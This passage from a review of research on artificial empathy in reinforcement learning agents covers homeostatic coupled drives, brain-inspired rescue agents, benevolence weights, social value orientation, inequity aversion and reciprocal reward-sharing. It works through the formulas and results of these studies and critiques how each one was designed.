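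An engineer still has to bring that about. Crable describes a design in which internal variables represent the machine's health, with undesired actions destabilizing them and good actions stabilizing them. Someone would have to decide which actions count as good, so the machine's concern for others would be only as sound as that person's choices. The ethical worry about artificial pain applies here too, and *Artificial consciousness* cites a call for a moratorium until 2050 on research into conscious machines. The worry is remote for the agents that researchers have trained, because their simulated bodies consist of little more than a single number.

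### Reward as the relief of a need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns the idea into a reward. Keramati and Gutkin proposed it in 2011, and Yoshida and Man built their experiments on it. An agent has a bodily variable, such as energy, with a desired value called the set point. Its drive *D* is the distance between the two, and its reward is the amount by which the drive falls from one step to the next:

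r_{t+1} = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

where β is a positive constant that sets the scale.

In one of their environments, the set point is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level and β is 100. Energy falls by 0.003 at every step, and a meal adds 0.1. If an agent with energy at −0.5 eats, its drive drops from 0.25 to about 0.16 and it earns a reward of 8.8. The same meal earns an agent at −0.1 only 1.0. An agent at +0.3 loses 6.8 by eating, because it moves further from the set point. The reward for eating therefore depends on the agent's energy level, unlike the fixed reward for an apple in Clean Up or Commons Harvest.

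Yoshida and Man add that the agent's body should be vulnerable, meaning that a failing body makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. Only one of their three environments fully meets this definition, because in the other two a hungry agent can act as well as a fed one until the episode ends.

### Sharing food

The primatologist Frans de Waal reported that brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man reduced this situation to a small game. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes some to its partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy turns low with probability 0.1 per step and stays low until the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent spends ten steps in a row at low energy. A partner that starts with high energy and gets no food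 lasts about 20 steps, an average of ten before its energy drops and ten after.

The researchers trained possessors under four conditions, with 20 runs of each. In the "none" condition, the possessor observed only its own energy and only its own drive counted. In the "cognitive" condition, it could also observe its partner's energy. In the "affective" condition, it could not observe its partner, but its reward depended on a coupled drive:

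D = D_self + 0.5 D_partner

The "full" condition combined the coupled drive with the ability to observe the partner.

Episodes stayed short in the none and cognitive conditions, where the possessor rarely passed food. Both agents survived much longer in the affective and full conditions, where episodes could run to 2,000 steps. The affective possessor could not detect when its partner's energy was low, and it passed food often, giving its partner more than it needed. The full possessor was most likely to pass food when its partner's energy was low.

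In the second environment, the partner was stuck at the left end of a row of five squares and the food was at the right end, so to help, the possessor had to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. The episode ended if either agent's energy left the range from −1 to 1. The third environment was an open field where both agents could move, forage and share. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could no longer move and would starve unless its partner fed it. Accidents could also drop an agent's energy straight to −0.7. Again, helping appeared only with the coupled drive. In one sequence from the affective condition, an agent collected food and carried it to a partner that could not move, which got the partner moving again.

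### Learning to read a partner's expression

In these first experiments, the simulator supplied the partner's exact energy level, which no animal can observe directly. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from its internal state. The network's weights were random, but both agents used the same network, much as members of a species share the muscles that produce a grimace.

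The possessor could observe both its own expression and its own energy, and it used these pairs to train a second network, the decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to its partner's expression, squared the energy estimate to get the partner's drive, and added half of that to its own drive. Unlike Watanabe's robot, which needed a caregiver to mirror its face before it could connect expressions with feelings, this agent needed only to observe itself. The method assumed that the partner's face expressed energy in the same way as the agent's own.

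The results below are for the row of squares, in steps survived, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| The decoder's estimate of the partner's energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled drive | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled drive and sight of the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
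| Coupled drive and the decoder's estimate | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at the set point and gets no food reaches −1 after 333 steps. Possessors that could only observe their partners therefore did about as well as if they had ignored them. With a trained decoder, coupling raised survival at least sixfold. Adding observation to coupling raised the average further, but the intervals overlap, so the extra benefit is less certain.

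The results in the right-hand column are harder to explain, because coupled possessors kept their partners alive for more than 1,000 steps on average even with an untrained decoder, which produces arbitrary estimates. Yoshida and Man had not expected this, and suggest that it may be related to energy being continuous here. One possible mechanism, which nobody has tested, is that a random decoder still gives some energy levels a lower score than others. The possessor would then earn reward by holding its partner near the lowest-scoring level, and a partner held almost anywhere between −1 and 1 stays alive. That would fit the very wide intervals, since some random decoders would give the lowest score to a level close to starvation. But it does not explain why nothing similar happened in the simpler food-sharing game, where a random decoder should sometimes favour feeding by chance.

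### Why observing a partner was not enough

The main finding is the contrast between observing and coupling. Much of this contrast follows from the reward and was predictable before training, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that affective empathy does something cognitive empathy cannot.

In the food-sharing game, passing food never improves the possessor's own energy, whereas eating guarantees that its energy will be high at the next step. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also concludes from a diagram of every possible transition that eating is always best for a possessor that regulates only itself.

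One might still expect a selfish possessor to keep its partner alive, because the partner's death ends the episode for both. But homeostatic reward gives it no reason to prolong the episode. Adding up the rewards over *T* steps without discounting, every intermediate drive cancels:

β(D₀ − D₁) + β(D₁ − D₂) + … + β(D_{T−1} − D_T) = β(D₀ − D_T)

Only the first and last drive values remain in the summed reward. An agent that satisfies its hunger and stays satisfied has received all the reward it can, however long it lives. Discounting adds no incentive to survive, because an agent already at its set point can expect at most zero further reward. The published reward also has no penalty for dying. A possessor in the cognitive condition could see its partner starve without losing any reward.

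The same cancellation means that the possessor would have lost little by sharing. Suppose its energy is high and it passes food once. There is a one-in-ten chance that its energy drops and it loses about 2.9β, but it regains the same amount by eating at the next step. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the expected loss is about 0.003β. In the row of squares, the possessor needs a meal roughly every 33 steps, and picking up and eating the food takes two steps. A delivery and the walk back take ten. The possessor therefore had time to feed both agents, but it gained nothing from feeding the other.

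In the open field, the possibility that a surviving partner might later return the favour gives an agent almost no selfish reason to help. An agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and at a discount factor of 0.99 a reward that far away is worth about two billionths of an immediate one. Leaving a stricken partner where it is even protects the agent, because accidents happen only while both agents can move.

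A small change to the reward would have made the cognitive condition a fairer test. If the possessor earned 1 for every step it survived, an indefinitely long life would be worth 100 and an episode that ended after 20 steps only about 18. A possessor that could observe its partner's energy would then have a strong incentive to feed it and the information to do so at the right time. Its help would be instrumental cooperation rather than care, but it would still be help without any coupling, which these experiments might appear to rule out.

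Coupling succeeds for an equally simple reason. Putting the coupled drive into the reward equation gives

r = β(D_self,t − D_self,t+1) + 0.5β(D_partner,t − D_partner,t+1)

The first term is the possessor's own homeostatic reward, and the second is half the reward that the partner would earn from the change in its drive. The coupling is therefore the weight of 0.5 that the designers chose to put on the partner's reward. Yoshida and Man describe it as joining the internal states of two agents, but in their equations the partner's hunger changes only the possessor's reward and never drains its energy.

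This matters for the name "affective empathy" because the reward plays no part once training is over. In the food-sharing game and the row of squares, an affective possessor cannot observe its partner, so nothing inside the trained agent changes when its partner goes hungry. It has learned a habit of giving. The full possessor does respond to hunger, but by observing its partner, which is cognitive empathy. During training, the coupling rewarded it for using what it observed.

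A well-trained agent in the cognitive condition was thus bound not to help. Yoshida and Man take this result as a sign that helping requires a motive beyond each individual's own homeostasis, but it shows this only for tasks where the helper gains nothing from its partner's survival. Success with the coupling was less certain, because the agent still had to learn how to help. The possessor on the row of squares had to discover a chain of actions in which the reward for helping comes only at the end, and it did so even when it also had to learn what its partner's expressions meant.

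### Relieving distress or caring about the other

The psychologist Daniel Batson asked whether people who help someone in distress want to relieve that person's suffering or their own. He tested this by making it easy for observers to leave. Observers moved only by their own distress will tend to leave, whereas those concerned for the sufferer will tend to stay and help.

When the simulator supplies the partner's true energy, the partner's hunger lowers a coupled agent's reward whether or not the agent sees it, so the agent can recover the loss only by feeding the partner. Such an agent would pass Batson's test of whether an observer still helps when it could look away instead.

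The result could be different when the possessor has to rely on its partner's expression. If the partner's energy is −0.8, its estimated drive is 0.64, which adds 0.32 to the possessor's own drive. If the possessor can turn away from its partner and the program treats an unseen partner as having no drive, turning away would earn a reward of 32 at once, while delivering a meal would earn about 7 and take several steps. Training would favour turning away and staying that way. If the program instead kept the last estimate until the partner came back into view, turning away would gain nothing.

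Yoshida and Man gave their agents no way to avoid seeing a partner, so they did not have to choose between these rules. The choice determines whether an agent behaves as if it were concerned for its partner or merely upset by it. It also puts the more lifelike design at a disadvantage, because an agent that has to read faces, as animals do, can learn to avoid them. That escape would not work for an agent with direct access to its partner's true state, which no animal could have.

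### Rescue agents modelled on the brain

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built a series of agents that raise the same question. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes agents based on an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions. An agent first explores a grid by itself. When it hits a dangerous object, its controls go wrong, so a command to move right takes it left. The mismatch between its expected and actual positions puts it in a state the researchers call artificial pain, and it turns red. It sees its own colour, and a network of simulated spiking neurons strengthens the connection between the sight of red and this state.

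Later the agent stands in a safe zone and observes another agent exploring a dangerous one. When the other agent gets hurt and turns red, the observer's own pain neurons activate. A separate group of neurons fires when the observer itself expresses pain but not when it only observes pain, so it does not turn red. This lets the network distinguish its own pain from another agent's, an ability that Singer's stricter definition of affective empathy requires and that Watanabe's robot lacked.

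The observer then moves about until it happens to touch a switch that opens a way out for its companion. The companion recovers and turns green, the observer's shared pain stops, and this relief serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. In time the observer learns the quickest route to the switch. Feng and colleagues say the agent "indirectly" helps itself by helping its companion. Batson's test was meant to detect this kind of self-interested motive. Their task gave the agent no competing goal and no easier way to end its pain, so it could not show whether the agent would have left instead of helping.

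Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, added a competing goal. Their agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching its own target. It can relieve its partner's distress by going to a different square and still reach its target afterwards, so the only penalty for helping comes from the detour. The researchers varied the agent's empathy by changing the number of inhibitory connections to its emotional neurons. At 95 per cent empathy, the agent helped in every episode once training had settled. It helped in five to nine episodes out of ten at 70 per cent, three to six at 45 per cent, and none at 20 per cent or below. Agents with moderate empathy helped mainly when the detour was short.

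Zhao and colleagues compare this pattern with findings that more empathic people behave more altruistically. The two are similar, but the experiment's design makes that similarity hard to avoid. Raising the empathy level raises the reward for relieving distress, and an agent that maximises reward will take a longer detour for a larger reward. The researchers also deliberately gave this reward extra weight to enforce a duty never to remain indifferent to others in distress.

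A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues showed that an agent that shares its partner's distress may relieve the distress signal without helping the partner. They introduced a partner that faked distress half the time. Over ten trials of 100 steps each, the empathic agent responded to real distress 124 times and to false alarms 63 times, and it reached its own target in only four trials. The researchers then added cognitive empathy by having the agent check whether its partner's surroundings matched the situations in which the agent itself had been hurt. With this check, the agent stopped responding to false alarms and reached its target in every trial, though the researchers acknowledge that this worked because the deception was crude.

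The same paper includes a game in which three agents share ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift adds 6 to every agent's reward and subtracts 4 from the reward of the agent that clears it. That agent gains 2 overall, so even a selfish agent should clear a drift if nobody else will. Agents with full empathy cleared about 8.5 drifts per episode and agents with none cleared about 0.3, while a standard Q-learning agent with no empathy cleared 4.3. Most of the inaction at zero empathy may therefore come from how this particular model learns, and 4.3 is a better baseline than 0.3 for judging what empathy added.

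The group's most recent agent no longer relies on shared distress. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes its task from a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash any vat next to it, but if it walks into one, it stays trapped until the episode ends. It learns from its own movements how valuable each situation would be under many randomly generated rewards, then applies those values to the trapped person. A separate empathy term rewards actions that improve the person's situation compared with doing nothing, and another term penalises needless damage.

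Tong and colleagues removed these terms one at a time. With only the reward for reaching the goal, the agent rescued the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes on one map, because smashing the vat in its way was a shortcut. On the other three maps that contained a trapped person, it did so in 0, 0.3 and 3.5 per cent. Adding the empathy term raised the rate to at least 99.8 per cent on all four. On the map with the shortcut, the rescue rate alone barely distinguishes the agent with the empathy term from the one without it.

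The agent from Tong and colleagues has no drive to regulate and feels nothing like pain when it detects a trapped person. Its only vulnerability is that it can get stuck in a vat itself. It still goes out of its way to help, because its designers rewarded it for improving someone else's situation. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled possessors had bodies to maintain and could starve, yet they let their partners die. These are toy worlds, and a robot among people might need a body of its own to understand what harms them, but a vulnerable body did not by itself make any of these agents helpful.

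## Giving another's reward a weight in the agent's own

Yoshida and Man's coupled drive amounted to a weight of 0.5 on the partner's reward. A designer can leave out the simulated body and add a term for the other agents' rewards, which the simulator supplies, to the agent's own reward. Researchers disagree about the form of this term, and the form determines whether the agents share, sacrifice themselves or attack each other.

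### Plain benevolence

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a weighted average of two players' rewards:

U = (1 − λ)R_self + λR_other

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with λ = 1 ignores its own. Dividing the combined reward by 1 − λ gives the agent's own reward plus *w* times its partner's, where *w* = λ/(1 − λ). Yoshida and Man's weight of *w* = 0.5 therefore corresponds to λ = 1/3.

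Peysakhovich and Lerer made their agent benevolent partly to raise its own long-run payoff. They studied the Stag Hunt, in which two players who hunt together earn 2 each, a player who forages earns 1, and a player who hunts alone gets gored. If being gored is worth −2, a selfish player expects 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from hunting, where *p* is the probability it assigns to its partner hunting. It expects 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if *p* is above 0.75. With λ = 0.5, the player also counts the harm to a partner it leaves to hunt alone, and the threshold falls to 0.375. Its greater willingness to hunt teaches its partner that hunting is safe, and both can end up with 2 instead of 1.

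Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's λ widens the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt. In their simulations of the two-player game, one benevolent player helped almost as much as two. Larger groups were harder to influence. With five agents in a star-shaped network, a benevolent agent at the centre could greatly improve the outcome, but it had little effect when everyone played everyone else. In a game where the lowest individual effort determined the group's success, even five benevolent agents coordinated poorly.

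The Stag Hunt is an easy test, because even a selfish player prefers to hunt once its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a true social dilemma, a partner may exploit a benevolent agent. They also avoided weights above 0.5, which can make an agent give up more than its partner gains. At λ = 0.8, for example, an agent would give up 3 units of its own reward to give its partner 1.

Mohamed and colleagues recently gave benevolent agents their partners' true rewards in larger dilemmas. In Escape Room, the agents reached the best possible total. In Clean Up, five of them produced 1,530 apples, more than any other learner compared, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. The agents had no incentive to avoid this inequality, since an apple adds the same amount to a benevolent agent's reward whichever of the others eats it.

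### A preferred division between self and others

Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave learning agents such an orientation. They drew on interdependence theory, which holds that people in a game respond to how they personally value the payoffs, rather than to the payoffs in the rules. They also wanted to know whether a population with varied preferences would do better than a uniform one.

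Their agents compare the others' average reward with their own and express the ratio as an angle:

θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

U = r − c|θ* − θ|

Here *r* is the agent's own reward, θ* is its target angle and *c* sets how much the target matters. An agent that earns 2 while the others average 6 observes an angle of about 72°. If its target is 45°, which means equal shares, it is 27° off and loses reward accordingly. A target of 0° corresponds to all the reward going to the agent, and 90° to all of it going to the others.

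Aiming for a 45° angle differs from benevolence, which is easy to miss because McKee and colleagues call agents that do so "prosocial". The angle depends only on the ratio between the agent's reward and the others', so an agent that has fallen behind can reach 45° by earning more or by making the others earn less. Mohamed and colleagues instead multiply the agent's own outcome by the cosine of the angle and the others' average by the sine, then add the two, so the others' gains raise the agent's reward at any angle between 0° and 90°.

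McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Clean Up or HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest with separate patches. The table gives the average total reward, with equality in brackets, where 1 means that all agents earned the same.

| Preferred angles in the population | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
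| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Altruists produced far more than selfish agents, but a few of them received most of the reward. Most altruists specialised in supporting the group. Since someone had to collect the apples, a minority did so despite preferring that others have them.

McKee and colleagues credit diversity with solving this problem. Median reward in HarvestPatch was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones, and in Clean Up it was 14.4 and 4.2. These figures are weaker evidence for diversity itself than they appear, because no uniform population was trained at 75°, so the best mixed populations differed from every uniform one in average concern as well as in variety. At 45°, the only average tested in both mixed and uniform populations, mixing made little difference.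 McKee and colleagues also chose *c* by testing all-altruist populations, which may have disadvantaged the other uniform populations.

The effect of concern on individual behaviour is clearer. Within one mixed population for each game, agents with higher preferred angles cleaned more of the river and more often spared the last apple in a patch. They also tended to set off for the river while apples were still in view, before the shortage began. These habits emerged through learning, but the designers had built in the concern behind them.

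### Envy and guilt

In their 2018 experiments, Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who wanted to explain why people in laboratory games give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. With N players, agent *i* receives

U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where each sum runs over the other players. The α term penalises the agent for being behind and the β term for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. For example, take an agent with 4 apples whose two companions have 6 and 1. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, envy subtracts 5 and guilt 0.075, leaving it with −1.075.

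Players in a sequential game eat at different moments, so the program compares running totals instead of single rewards. At every step, it multiplies each total by a fixed factor and then adds the new reward. An apple therefore keeps adding to the penalty after it is eaten, and β = 0.05, which gave some of the best results, is a stronger penalty than it seems. If the factor were 0.95, one apple would add 20 to the player's running totals, summed over the steps that followed. The penalty for eating it while ahead of everyone would then be about 0.05 × 20 = 1, equal to the reward for the apple.

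Hughes and colleagues expected inequity aversion to help by giving agents an earlier signal of overharvesting. The harm from overharvesting comes late, which makes it hard for learning algorithms to link it to its cause, but the inequality appears as soon as an agent takes too much. Their results fit this explanation, since delaying the envy or guilt signal removed its benefit.

Guilt worked best in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned the river and the group earned a large total reward. Envy did not help there, because fining a player who stays in the orchard does not make cleaning attractive. In the harvesting game, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It used its beam to fine the others for overeating, and the group lost a great deal of reward to the fines.

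Guilt puts a positive weight on the rewards of those who have less, while envy puts a negative weight on the rewards of those who have more. The envious agents' motive is close to schadenfreude. They protected the commons because their fines deterred overeating, which happened to benefit the group as well. The motive was clearer in a simpler game, where two players sat in separate rooms and one had twice as many apples as the other. Envious agents pressed a button that removed the richer player's apples, although they gained none themselves. In a similar game, guilty agents gave away apples from their own supply.

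Inequity aversion has had mixed results in later studies. In Clean Up, agents that Mohamed and colleagues penalized strongly for being ahead stopped eating. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. In Commons Harvest, inequity-averse agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total reward averaged −1,935.

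Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined benevolence and fairness in one formula and applied it to future returns instead of past rewards. For two players with positive returns it is

U = (aR_self^ρ + (1 − a)R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *a* is the weight on the agent's own return. At ρ = 1 this is plain benevolence. As ρ falls, inequality counts for more, until only the poorer player's return matters. If *a* is 0.5 and the returns are 1 and 9, the agent values the outcome at 5 when ρ is 1 and at 4 when ρ is 0.5, whereas it values an equal split of 5 and 5 at 5 in both cases. Agents with this objective earned more in total, and shared it more equally, than selfish or inequity-averse agents in Clean Up and the harvesting game. Wei and colleagues attribute the contributions to the altruistic part and the mutual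 behaviour to the fairness part.

### Predicting a partner and valuing its outcome

An agent that uses any of these formulas must both anticipate its partner and give weight to its partner's reward, which makes it hard to tell which produces cooperation. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built an agent in which they could vary the two separately. The agent uses active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which agents choose actions that minimise expected free energy. In their game, this is the negative of the expected payoff, with a bonus for learning about the partner in some versions. The agent weights its own payoff by 1 − λ and its partner's by λ, as in plain benevolence.

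The game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

Suppose the partner cooperates. Cooperating gives both players 3, which the agent values at 3. Defecting gives the agent 5 and its partner nothing, which the agent values at 5(1 − λ). Cooperating is better when 3 > 5(1 − λ), which means λ is above 0.4.

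If the partner defects, cooperating gives the agent 0 and the partner 5, which is worth 5λ to the agent. Defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.2. In general, if the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is better when λ is above (1 + *p*)/5.

Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's by 2 and raises the partner's by 3. The agent therefore needs a smaller λ to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. An agent with λ = 0.3 would prefer to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, the reverse of what sustains cooperation between selfish players.

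Albarracin and colleagues paired agents with equal weights for 100 rounds and repeated each pairing 20 times. Some agents used only a fixed method to predict their partner. Others also learned, by keeping many guesses about the partner's habits and λ and favoring those that predicted its moves. The table gives the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated.

| λ of both agents | With learning about the partner | Without it |
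|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| 0.40 | 0.530 | 0.285 |
| 0.50 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| 0.70 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

Cooperation rose steeply around the calculated thresholds, though not in a single jump, because the agents chose with some randomness. Learning about the partner helped most near the boundary and made almost no difference above it.

Pairs of selfish agents (λ = 0) defected in every round without learning. With learning, both agents still defected in 96 per cent of rounds and almost never cooperated together. Pairs with the same learning and λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

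The result at λ = 0 was predictable, just as it was for Yoshida and Man's uncoupled possessors. The agents in this comparison considered only the current round, where defection gives a selfish player a higher reward whatever its partner does, so no forecast could have changed its choice. A selfish agent that looked two rounds ahead could behave differently against a tit-for-tat player, who copies its last move. Cooperating and then defecting would earn 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice would earn 5 + 1 = 6. The agent would start by cooperating, and if it made a new two-round plan every round, it would never defect.

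Albarracin and colleagues saw a similar effect in agents with λ = 0.3, which cooperated with a tit-for-tat player 47 per cent of the time when they planned one round ahead and 95 per cent when they planned two. Better prediction and foresight together can give an agent a reason to cooperate, although better prediction does not make it put more weight on its partner's reward.

### When concern is not returned

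An agent with fixed concern for others can be exploited. When Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent with λ = 0.6 with one at 0, the first kept cooperating, the second kept defecting, and the gap between their rewards averaged 4.99 per round out of a possible 5. Misjudging its partner does not explain the caring agent's losses. It also cooperated with a player programmed always to defect, even though its forecasts of that player's moves had a Brier score of 0.001 (the average squared error, where 0 is perfect).

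The agent's own objective gave it no reason to stop cooperating. It valued being exploited at 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation, while defecting in return was worth only 1. The agent also meets this field's strictest behavioural test of care, since it kept helping when helping brought it no other gain. A designer who wants to prevent exploitation therefore has to make the agent's concern conditional.

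Punishment is one option, but the envious agent in the harvesting game showed how much reward can be lost to it. Guilt alone offers little protection against exploitation. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation in Clean Up required a large share of the group to be guilty.

Another option is for the players to sign a contract. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calculates the self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while still preferring to cooperate. It is 3/4 in one of the games analysed there, and 0.6 with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Unlike a private weight, a contract protects a cooperator, because it actually transfers reward between the players. With those payoffs, if each player gives the other 40 per cent of what it earns, a lone cooperator receives 2 instead of nothing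 and the defector keeps 3, no more than it would have earned by cooperating.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* extends the method to grid worlds by training agents selfishly and then gradually raising the share of reward they give away. With seven agents, the group's total reward averaged 295 when each agent kept 33 per cent of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29 per cent. A completely impartial agent would keep one seventh, or 14 per cent, so the agents could resolve the dilemma while still favouring themselves. But the method works only if everyone agrees to the contract and someone can enforce it.

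Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, let each agent decide separately how generous to be to each partner. Their agent, LASE, gives away part of its reward, and what it gives it loses. The share that agent *i* gives to partner *j* is

w_ij = [Q(j's actual action) − expected Q over j's predicted actions] / [(N − 1)(Q_max − Q_min)]

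where Q is the return that agent *i* expects for itself, and the maximum and minimum are over the actions *j* could have taken. Agent *i* predicts *j*'s actions by simulating what *j* can see. Negative shares become zero.

For example, suppose four agents are playing Clean Up, and agent *i* expects a return of 10 if *j* cleans and 4 if *j* eats. If *i* assigns the two actions equal probability, its expected return is 7. If *j* then cleans, *i* gives *j* (10 − 7)/(3 × 6), or one sixth, of its own reward. If *j* eats, *j* gets nothing from *i*.

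Two LASE agents learned to cooperate with a probability of about 0.93 in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfish learners ended up defecting. In Clean Up, a LASE agent gave more to a partner programmed to clean than to one programmed to eat, and Kong and colleagues report that it stops giving to partners that constantly exploit it. They also placed one LASE agent among three selfish learners. Its gifts led one selfish learner to clean, while the LASE agent and the other two ate. When they replaced the LASE agent with one trained to maximise the group's reward, the new agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing, although the group's total reward was similar.

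Gifts also made groups more equal. In a group of four LASE agents, one agent did all the cleaning and received the largest gifts from the others. Equality was about 0.80, compared with 0.50 in a group whose members all maximised the group's total reward.

Kong and colleagues call this mechanism empathy, but it measures how useful the partner is to the giver and ignores what the partner needs. A LASE agent would have given nothing to the helpless partner in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game, who could do nothing for the possessor, and the partner would have starved. A LASE agent also gives less to partners whose help it has come to expect. If agent *i* in the example were 90 per cent sure that *j* would clean, it would give *j* one thirtieth of its reward instead of one sixth, and if it were certain, it would give nothing. LASE avoids exploitation by rewarding unexpected help, which is closer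 to exchange than to care.

Albarracin and colleagues propose making λ depend on the partner's estimated concern, though they have not yet built such an agent. The more recent *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) looks for an agent that can sustain cooperation, resist exploitation and get a defector to cooperate while learning only from its own reward. Partner-dependent concern could still count as care if the agent gave some weight to the rewards of partners who could never repay it, and withdrew that weight only from partners who took advantage. To distinguish this from ordinary reciprocity, an experimenter would need to include a partner that needs help and has nothing to offer in return.

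### Who sets the weight?

In most of this work, the researchers choose the weight. Hughes and colleagues and McKee and colleagues tried a range of values and kept those that gave the best results, while Albarracin and colleagues set λ by hand. LASE adjusts its gifts automatically, but it follows a rule that its designers wrote. Some researchers have instead used simulated evolution to choose the social rewards.

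Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the weight from human data. They used the choices, outcomes and happiness ratings from an existing brain-imaging dataset, but not the scans. The 40 participants had chosen between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and had regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered participants' happiness when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. They treat this difference, 1.118, as guilt.

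Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery task. If an agent took the risky option and its partner's result fell below the lottery's average, the agent lost reward equal to the shortfall times the weight. They compared four weights by how often the agents chose the safe option.

| Weight on the partner's shortfall | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
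| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 0.459 |
| Human participants | 0.484 |

The match with human choices is close, but the evidence for the weight is very weak. Its standard error was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, and the test for a positive effect gave *p* = 0.44. The data are about as compatible with a large negative weight as with a large positive one. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the estimate is not significant and treat it as a starting assumption. They also trained each condition with only one random seed. Testing the trained agents on 1,000 episodes measures their safe rates precisely, but does not show how much those rates would vary if the training were repeated. The small advantage of a weight of 1.118 over a weight of 1 could be due to chance.

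The human figure and the agents' weight are also in different units. The human figure is in points of happiness per bad outcome, whereas the agents' weight multiplies a shortfall in payoff. If the participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10 instead, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, and the trained agents would probably have behaved much like the selfish ones. People may also choose the safe option because they dislike risk to their own money, in which case the guilt penalty reflects caution rather than guilt.

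A better estimate and a conversion from happiness to payoff could fix the problems with statistics and units, but the designer would still have to decide whether the human level of guilt is right for the agent. The participants in this dataset, whose choices served as the target, took the gamble on their partner's behalf slightly more than half the time.

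## Agents that use themselves as a model of others

Most agents that give weight to another's reward get its true value from the simulator. A delivery robot can't directly observe how much a pedestrian minds being brushed aside, and Mohamed and colleagues point out that different manufacturers have no reason to make their self-driving cars report their objectives to one another. Outside a simulator, an agent must therefore estimate another's reward before it can give that reward any weight.

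One way to estimate another agent's rewards is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers them from its behaviour. This requires assumptions about how the other agent makes decisions, and many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, an agent whose only reward is 1 per apple acts exactly like one whose only reward is 100 per apple.

An agent that uses self-reference instead judges another's situation by the reward or value it would expect for itself in that position, much as people fear for a tightrope walker because they would be afraid on the rope. Yoshida and Man's possessor did something similar when it learned to read its own expression and then applied the decoder to its partner. Self-reference works even if the other acts foolishly, because an agent that walks off a ledge by mistake is still in a bad position. But it supplies only an estimate of how good or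 bad the other's situation is, which is cognitive empathy. In most of the systems below, a designer also chose how much weight to give that estimate.

### Early proposals

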